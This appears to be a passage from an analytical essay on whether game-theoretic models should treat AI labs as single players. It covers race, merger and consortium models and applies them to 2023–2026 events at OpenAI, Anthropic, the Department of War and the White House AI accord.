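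Economists call this the merger paradox. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds showed in 1983 that it also appears in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price depends on the total. With identical firms, constant costs and a straight-line demand curve, a merger reduces the combined profit of the firms involved unless it includes at least 80% of the industry. In Vohra and Ray's cartel example, two of the three identical firms together earn 18 if they stay separate and 16 if they merge. The merged firm cuts its sales from 6 units to 4 to raise the price, and the outsider takes advantage by raising its own sales from 3 to 4.

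So when two of three competitors merge, they gain if they are labs in the research contest but lose if they are firms in Cournot competition. As in the Shapley calculations, savings or better research from pooling staff and computers could change either result.

Whether a merger is profitable also depends on how outsiders react. When firms compete by setting prices for similar products, outsiders usually respond to a merger by raising their own prices, which helps the merged firm. Segal's condition for a profitable merger takes each coalition's worth as fixed, so it leaves out such reactions. In an AI race, a consortium that slows down needs to know whether outsiders will slow down too or speed up.

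### How the number of firms affects a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share devoted to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

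No single owner of the whole industry would do that. In an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. According to the article, if one firm could credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much labs would slow down if they followed a common rule. In the model, each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan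 compares labs that choose their own shares with labs under a common rule, which sets one share for all of them to maximise their total payoff. A single player in charge of identical labs would choose the same share.

The difference comes down to how much a month's delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, before it is worth the wait. For the single player, the required reduction is the monthly discount rate, *r*. For each of *N* racing labs it is

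*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because each lab counts only 1/*N* of the hazard that its speed adds. The second term is there because a lab that gets ahead takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, which is no gain to the labs as a whole. With Gan's numbers, a single player accepts a month's delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, while each of three racing labs holds out for 0.083.

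| | Computing power spent on research | Length of race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |

A model that merged the three labs into one player would therefore predict a 6% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the two models disagree by much less.

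If one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Rivals may not slow down at all. When one lab in an evenly matched race of *N* labs slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab would be worth without it. That threshold is 3 times with three labs and 8 times with four, so a small act of restraint is more likely to backfire in a race with more labs.

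Separate labs can also behave like one player without an agreement. In Gan's model, this happens if every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. Each lab's research then speeds up all the labs equally, so none can get ahead, and each bears the full risk that its research creates. The labs end up at the same pace as under the common rule. This is an ideal case, because real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

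### Firms that can watch each other

In Gan's model, the labs choose a fixed research share. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

If the hazard is low, the only equilibrium of the kind studied is for both firms to race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that are level with each other pause until safety research catches up. At intermediate hazard levels, either can happen.

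Suppose the two firms are level and one pauses. At first this does nothing for safety, because the risk depends only on the leading firm and the other one is still racing. But that firm is now alone in front, so its own speed determines the risk to its profits. If the hazard is high enough, it would rather wait for safety research than press on. Both firms can foresee this, so two rivals may show as much restraint as a single owner without signing an agreement. When the hazard is in the middle range, though, a modeller can't tell from the firms' goals and the size of the risk whether they will race.

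A joint owner can be less cautious than competing firms. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits. Competing firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments for free. A single-player model of such an industry could therefore predict release later or earlier than it would actually happen.

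### Countries as players

Models of international races often treat a whole country as one player. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added risk.

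Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 25%. If neither country accelerates, each expects 6. If only one does, it expects 8 − *c* and the other expects 4 − *c*. If both do, each expects 6 − *c*.

When *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and they end up with 5 each instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When *c* is 3, each wants to match the other, so both accelerating and neither accelerating are equilibria. A single player controlling both countries would keep to the baseline at any positive *c*, because accelerating changes only who wins.

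Abraham and colleagues assume that companies follow their country's priorities. This is the execution condition again, and it isn't obviously true. In Gan's model, three labs race each other without any foreign rival, so a government that chose the baseline would still have to make its own labs comply. Other models share the assumption. For example, the two players in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) are the United States and China, which sabotage each other in a one-off game.

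Roussel and colleagues mention the problem among the limitations of their two-state model. They write that each state's policy comes from many people inside it, who are playing "nested games" of their own. An American governing party, for example, also wants to win the next presidential election.

Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser of the race gets nothing, there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. By their formulas, a state will pause as long as its rival does if it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If it thinks losing control would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, it will pause even if its rival races.

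An election might replace a president who puts this ratio at 10 with one who puts it at 1. The state would then switch from always pausing to always racing, whatever its rival does. A model that gives the state one fixed set of goals would not capture this change, and a rival that knows an election is coming may not trust the pause.

### When a coalition's worth depends on outsiders

In the research contest, a coalition has no single worth *v*(*S*) from which to calculate a Shapley value. Suppose lab A competes with labs B, C and D.

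| How the other three labs are organised | What A earns |
|---|---|
| All separate | 1/16 |
| Two merged, one separate | 1/9 |
| All merged | 1/4 |

A's worth is four times as high when its rivals unite, even though A itself hasn't changed. In 1963, Robert Thrall and William Lucas dealt with such cases by using a partition function, which gives each coalition a separate worth for every way the outsiders might be grouped.

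In the four-lab contest, whether A and B should merge depends on what C and D will do. If C and D stay separate, A and B's joint earnings fall from 1/8 to 1/9. If C and D respond by merging, the contest has two players, and A and B's joint earnings rise to 1/4.

Partition functions need far more information than *v*(*S*). Four players can form 15 coalitions, but a full partition function for them has 37 entries. Ten players can form 1,023 coalitions, and the function has 562,595 entries. Nobody could estimate that many payoffs for real labs, so modellers usually assume a rule for what outsiders do, such as staying separate or all uniting. Which consortia seem worthwhile then depends heavily on the rule chosen.

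### How large a consortium can be before it breaks up

In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed that a cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists later applied this test to environmental treaties. The test assumes that if one member leaves, the rest stay together.

If every lab in the research contest joins one consortium, the consortium is sure to win and needs to spend almost nothing, so its members share nearly the whole prize. A lab that leaves faces one united rival and earns 1/4 of the prize. With three labs, each member gets about 1/3 and would stay. With four, each gets about 1/4 and is indifferent between staying and leaving. With five, each gets about 1/5 and would gain by leaving. If there are five or more labs in the contest, some member would gain by leaving whatever the consortium's size.

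The prediction changes if labs think further ahead. Suppose one of five labs leaves and earns 1/4, while the other four earn 1/16 each. If one of those four also left, it would earn 1/9 as long as the last three stayed together. But each of the three would then do better alone, so they would split up too, and all five labs would end up with 1/25 each. The four can foresee this, so they stay together even though the fifth has left. In Vohra and Ray's cartel of three identical firms, by contrast, foresight keeps all three in.

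Treaty models concern a benefit that everyone shares, such as clean air or safety research that any lab can use. Suppose there are ten labs. Each unit of safety research is worth 1 to every lab, and doing *q* units costs a lab *q*²/2. A lab on its own does one unit. In a consortium of *k* labs that maximises its members' total payoff, each member does *k* units, because each unit is worth *k* to the members in total.

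| Labs in the consortium | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

In this model, at most three labs will stay together in a consortium, however many labs there are. Each outsider earns more than each member because it gets the same research and pays for less of it. If all ten labs joined, each would be about five times as well off as with no consortium, but each would also have the strongest incentive to leave.

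The economist Scott Barrett found in 1994 that an environmental treaty countries are free to leave can attract many members only when full cooperation would gain them little.

A consortium could try to stop this by making its agreement void unless all ten labs sign. Refusing would then leave a lab with 9.5 instead of 50. But if one lab refused, the other nine could still earn 41.5 each by going ahead without it, so the lab may not believe they would abandon the agreement. A better defence might be to keep the safety research from outsiders, but that would make the outsiders' AI more dangerous to everyone, including the members.

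### Whether labs can bind one another

Members of a consortium may gain by breaking their agreement. Suppose two labs in the research contest agree to halve their spending from 1/4 to 1/8. Each then earns 3/8 instead of 1/4. If one secretly raises its spending to about 0.23, it earns 0.42. The other earns 0.23, which is less than the 1/4 it would have earned with no agreement.

The prospect of future contests can discourage cheating. Suppose the labs compete for a new prize every month, and a lab that discovers cheating returns to full spending permanently. If cheating takes one month to discover, the agreement holds as long as the chance that each contest is followed by another is above about 26%. If it takes ten months, that chance has to be above 87%. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a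 firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In a race to AGI, the last prize may also be by far the largest. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, and that no rounds remain afterwards to punish anyone who defects. A consortium is therefore likely to be weakest just before the finish, when its members need it most. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways to verify what each side is doing. Gan adds that even if every lab has complied so far, each could still improve its odds by secretly speeding up. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves that incentive in place, because it commits six companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

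Even if labs could verify an agreement, the law might forbid them to sign it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have therefore had to decide when a group counts as one actor. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single enterprise and can't conspire with each other. In *American Needle* (2010), it held that the teams of the National Football League were not a single enterprise when they licensed their logos jointly, because each team had its own interests. Section 1 therefore applies to agreements among independent labs in a consortium but not to agreements within a fully merged lab, although regulators can try to block the merger.

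Antitrust law treats some joint work more leniently. Under Department of Justice guidance that Gan cites, qualifying research ventures and standard-setting fall under the "rule of reason", so a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan argues for distinguishing standards on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

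An agreement on pace is a hard case under competition law because it delays better products. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though the companies hadn't fixed any prices. A lab's lawyers could reply that an AI consortium would be trying to reduce harm rather than save money on reducing it, but the lab would be taking a legal risk by relying on that argument.

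Labs have found it easier to agree to share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. The agreement gives the forum no say over what a lab builds or when, so it doesn't make the members one player.

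Race models differ on whether such sharing makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms hold back. Teams in the first model choose their safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by choosing a lower level. Firms in the second can use the information to detect a rival that stops holding back. Sharing is therefore more likely to help labs that are already exercising some restraint.

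In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project was safety-conscious and shared OpenAI's values. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why such a promise could be valuable. Suppose three hostile labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and each knows the others' capabilities. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second lab, so it is only 0.1. If the second lab withdraws, the leader's lead and safety level both rise to 0.6, even before it gets any help.

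But the leader will take the extra precautions only if it believes the promise. The charter let OpenAI judge which rivals shared its values and how close they were to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI also made the promise before it had a for-profit arm. A rival relying on it today would have to believe that OpenAI's board, managers, investors and staff would all accept giving up the prize, or that those who objected couldn't stop it.

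## What recent conflicts within and between labs show

Recent events at AI labs, from the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 to a White House agreement in 2026, suggest how well single-player and several-player models fit real behaviour. They illustrate the theory but can't test it, because anyone who already knows how a dispute ended can choose factions and goals that lead to that ending. It helps to give the single player only goals that the lab or its leaders had stated beforehand, and to count a faction as a player only if it could have changed the outcome. The sample is still skewed, because disputes make the news more often than decisions on which a lab's factions agree, so these cases probably make labs look more divided than they are.

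### OpenAI dismisses and reinstates Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

Late on Sunday, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed it too, although he had voted to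 dismiss Altman. By Tuesday night Altman had a deal to return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The parties' disagreement points on Monday were roughly as follows.

| Party | What it could expect without a deal |
|---|---|
| Directors | Legal control of OpenAI, with few staff left to run it |
| Altman | A research team at Microsoft |
| Staff | Jobs at Microsoft, but OpenAI shares that might be worth little |
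| Microsoft | Most of OpenAI's researchers and a licence to its existing technology, but a damaged investment |
| Other investors | Shares in a company without a workforce |

The directors' position is the hardest to judge because it depends on what they wanted. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If they meant it, a breakdown was less frightening to them than most outsiders assumed. But after Nadella's offer, a breakdown would probably have meant the same people carrying on the same research at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors would have no say in it. The directors had also looked for their own alternative. Reuters reported that they asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about a merger, and that he declined.

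The staff had a lot to gain from acting together. An employee who quit alone would have given up valuable shares and done OpenAI little damage, but 700 leaving together could have taken most of the company's value with them. In Stancsics's model of one indispensable player and many small ones, if half the staff could produce 84% of the output, the staff would get a fifth of the total by bargaining separately and half by bargaining as one. The comparison is loose because the staff were demanding a change of leadership, not a share of a payment. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so an employee who signed early had less to fear if too few colleagues followed.

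A single-player model of OpenAI has to start with someone's goals. It predicts that Altman stays out if the player has the directors' goals, since they had the legal power to keep him out, and that he is never dismissed if the player has his goals. Bendor and Hammond would insist on also considering a player that can learn. In that version, OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, discovered that it would lose nearly all its staff as a result, and reversed the decision. This explains the reversal but not why three directors lost their seats, because a player who corrects a mistake has no reason to remove itself.

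The single-player model also cannot represent Microsoft's most effective move, which was to bypass the directors and make an offer to the staff. The model failed here as it did in the invented audit example, where it stopped working once the government could pay factions separately.

A model with directors, staff, Altman and Microsoft as players fits much better. It would have been less useful on the Friday, though, because nobody knew then whether Microsoft would hire the staff or whether the staff would act together. With different guesses about either, the same model could have predicted that the directors would win.

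OpenAI may have become more like a single player after 2023, because some people who disagreed with its direction left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on long-term AI safety, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and kept releasing products. When dissenters leave, the remaining members have more similar goals, so modelling OpenAI as a single player might work in 2024 even though it failed in 2023.

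### Anthropic refuses the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is better evidence for the single-player model. The department already used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, on classified networks. In early 2026 it demanded permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

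In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to give up the two limits. He wrote that the department had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. He also promised that Anthropic would help the department switch to another supplier if it dropped Claude.

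The talks collapsed, and the department carried out the second threat. It decided to do so on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day, as Amodei (2026) reported in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Anthropic then filed two lawsuits because the department had relied on two separate laws.

The courts have ruled once for each side so far. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the department had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the rulings differ because only the law in the first case requires the government to show a bad motive. Foretek's *Feds Urge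 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked on 13 October for the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to grant the request.

A single player with the goals in Amodei's February statement would refuse the department's terms and accept the consequences, and Anthropic did so for at least nine months. It lost its military contracts, and the department barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic puts its losses at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has checked that figure. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading,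 the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still complaining on television about the company's terms, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Models with several players can also explain the refusal. Perhaps the founders, trustees, staff and investors all supported it, or perhaps the investors objected but couldn't stop it. The absence of a public revolt inside Anthropic doesn't show which explanation is right. The single-player model has the advantage of giving the right answer here with far less information, but the case doesn't show that Anthropic's factions agree.

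An outsider who models a lab as a single player still has to describe its goals correctly. Amodei objected to two uses and called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". Michael described a much wider refusal, saying that Anthropic wouldn't let the department use its software for battlefield management or weapons development. A negotiator who believed Michael would expect no deal on most military work, even though Amodei's account leaves room for a deal on nearly all of it.

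The judges in Washington also reasoned about Anthropic as a single actor. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse national-security tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what the company does, not why. Under that test, it doesn't matter which faction wanted the limits. Steptoe notes that the department's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A lab whose product enforces its policy meets the execution condition more easily than one that relies on its staff to carry the policy out.

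### OpenAI signs while some of its staff object

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Employees of OpenAI and Google were already signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The signers asked both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the department's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. The deal therefore tested how much OpenAI's staff could influence its leaders.

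The number of signatures grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on the day of the deal. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google employees. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

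A single player with the goals of OpenAI's leaders would accept the deal if it thought the terms were good enough. A model in which the staff could block the deal, as they had effectively blocked Altman's dismissal, would predict a refusal if most of them agreed with the signers. OpenAI accepted the deal, so the single-player model predicted the main decision better.

The staff had much less power than in 2023. By Engadget's count, only about 50 or 60 of the signers worked at OpenAI, which by then employed thousands. They were making a request, whereas the signers in 2023 had threatened to leave and had somewhere to go. Nolan reports one resignation over the deal, by Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics. She said surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

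The details of the deal are harder to attribute to one player. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. As technical safeguards, OpenAI would also run the models on its own cloud systems, keep control of its safety software, and involve staff with security clearances.

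The original contract therefore tied many of its limits to existing law. Amodei had argued that the law was the problem, because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported the next day that, according to Axios' sources, the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision.

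OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. This explanation is equally consistent with a single player that noticed a gap and closed it and with a company whose leaders made some concessions to their staff. The change came three days after the deal, when employees, a rival's chief executive and the press were all criticising OpenAI at once. The test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose needs changes that affect one faction at a time, which this episode doesn't provide.

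Staff objections sometimes change a lab's decision. In 2018, they contributed to Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Someone who modelled Google as a single player with its managers' goals would therefore have been wrong about what Google would do, but might have been right about whether the military would get its software.

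In 2026, the staff of different labs didn't all want the same thing either. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 people working on AI at Google wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for limits like Anthropic's. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, later asked Google to refuse all classified work, because they couldn't know how the military used the technology on an isolated network. Google was reportedly close to a classified deal without Anthropic's protections. Another group of workers, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, also wanted Google, Microsoft and Amazon to disclose contracts with immigration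 agencies. Conceding the two limits would have satisfied the first group but not the others, so a model that treats "the staff" as one player would also be wrong here.

### Could the labs have refused together?

"We Will Not Be Divided" in effect asked for an exclusion agreement, in which neither company would supply the department on terms the other had refused. As with the hospital project, such an agreement is most valuable, and most tempting to break, when the buyer needs only one supplier.

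A small game with invented payoffs shows how the two models differ. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose whether to hold out for limits or accept the department's terms. If both hold out, the department agrees to limits half the time and otherwise contracts with neither lab. A contract with limits is worth 3 to each lab. A contract without limits is worth 1 to OpenAI and −5 to Anthropic, which objects to the uses it would allow. A lab that accepts alone gains another 1 by taking its rival's business, and a lab that holds out alone loses 2 because the department punishes it.

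| | OpenAI holds out | OpenAI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds out | Anthropic 1.5, OpenAI 1.5 | Anthropic −2, OpenAI 2 |
| Anthropic accepts | Anthropic −4, OpenAI −2 | Anthropic −5, OpenAI 1 |

A single player who maximised the labs' total would have both labs hold out, for a total of 3. As separate players, Anthropic does better by holding out and OpenAI does better by accepting, regardless of what the other does. This matches the actual outcome, in which Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed. OpenAI would also hold out if it thought the department was more than two-thirds likely to give in to a joint refusal.

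The game leaves out OpenAI's view that its contract protected its red lines better than Anthropic's earlier one had. If that was right, signing was worth more to OpenAI than the table shows, and it had even less reason to hold out. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. A single player in charge of both labs might have made the same requests, but it would be very unlikely to have the labs' leaders quarrel in public, as Amodei and Altman did when Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman responded with veiled criticism of Anthropic.

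Some employees were more united across labs than their companies were. On the day Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting it, signing in a personal capacity. A game in which each lab is one player and each person belongs to exactly one lab cannot represent such a group, although it is unclear whether the brief affected either ruling.

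The government wasn't obviously a single player either. According to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Michael said in May that the government as a whole was handling Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate national-security matter. The appeals court's ruling doesn't stop other parts of the government from buying Anthropic's products. Amodei had complained that two of the department's threats contradicted each other, since one implied Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security. This is poor evidence that the department was divided, because a single bargainer may threaten whatever would hurt most. The military's continued use of Claude during a war is better evidence, though even a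 single player would need time to replace software it relied on.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the same week that it refused the department's terms, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous capabilities. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

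Anthropic gave way on one promise and, two days later, accepted heavy losses to keep another. A single player could easily make both decisions, so they need not mean that different factions won the two arguments. What a pause achieves depends on what rivals do. If a lab without a lead stops, its rivals pass it and the danger may be no smaller. But if Anthropic's objection is to taking part in mass surveillance, it can avoid doing so by refusing, whether or not a rival agrees to help. Keeping the first promise would also have put Anthropic's place in the race at risk, while keeping the second risked its business with one customer.

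In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the new policy resembles that strategy. So the change is evidence that Anthropic behaves like one player and that the industry doesn't. A single owner of all the labs would have no competitors, so it would have no reason to make its policy depend on having a lead.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

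Between July and September 2026, the idea of slowing down spread well beyond Anthropic. More than 1,100 employees of rival firms signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

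Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Three days after the essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns.

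The labs behaved much as separate players who fear losing the race would. Such players would move first on steps that barely set them back in the race, match one another on those steps, and make anything that affects speed depend on what the others do. A single player that wanted to slow down would have done so, since it would have had nobody to persuade and no reason to start with evaluators. If it had not wanted to slow down, none of its chief executives would have been calling for a slowdown.

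Amodei's essay is consistent with the February policy change. A lab may refuse to slow down alone and still want everyone to slow down together, like the countries in Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. A change in who held power at Anthropic could also explain the essay, but it is simpler to model Anthropic as one player with the same goals in both months.

The first step could make the second easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see what their rivals have built, and evaluators inside every lab might provide some of that information. But evaluators who watch for dangerous behaviour may not measure how fast a lab's AI is advancing, and they can't reassure rivals about a lab that hasn't let them in.

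OpenAI's matching pledge could result from two labs acting as separate players, even though it looks like joint action. Each lab might want the reputation that comes with outside evaluators, or each might expect regulators to require them soon. A promise to match is also a strategy one player can use to respond to another. The pledge would suggest a consortium only if the labs had given a shared body the power to decide, and neither had.

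Zuckerberg's response matters most for the second step. In Gan's model, when one lab in an evenly matched race slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for finishing first is large enough. With five labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, for example), the prize would have to be more than 15 times what a lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, a lab that slows down gives its rivals a reason to speed up. The real labs aren't evenly matched, so the number is only a rough guide, but the model may help explain why one reluctant competitor can discourage the others from slowing down. Antitrust law is another reason for labs to be careful about any agreement on pace.

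Meta's delay of Muse shows that a lab can slow one of its own products without joining a group. Zuckerberg may have reasoned that each company would suffer enough from releasing an unsafe model to be careful without a common rule. That is plausible for harm to a company's own customers or reputation, but less convincing for a catastrophe, because a lab that chooses its speed alone doesn't count the harm to everyone else.

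The staff's role in the episode is the least clear. Like the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", the signers worked for competing companies and supported a common cause. Amodei's essay had nearly the same title as their statement, but this doesn't show that they persuaded him. If Anthropic's leaders already wanted an industry-wide slowdown, they would have said so without the signatures. Signing a statement also doesn't withdraw labour, so employees at any lab whose leaders disagreed had yet to show that they could slow that lab down.

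### Six firms sign a White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

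Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. The signers would also meet regularly to develop common standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing and contrasts it with a June presidential order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of advanced models before release.

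The accord's wording treats the signers as separate. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Each firm can choose its own inspector and, at least until the signers agree on standards, decide what counts as passing.

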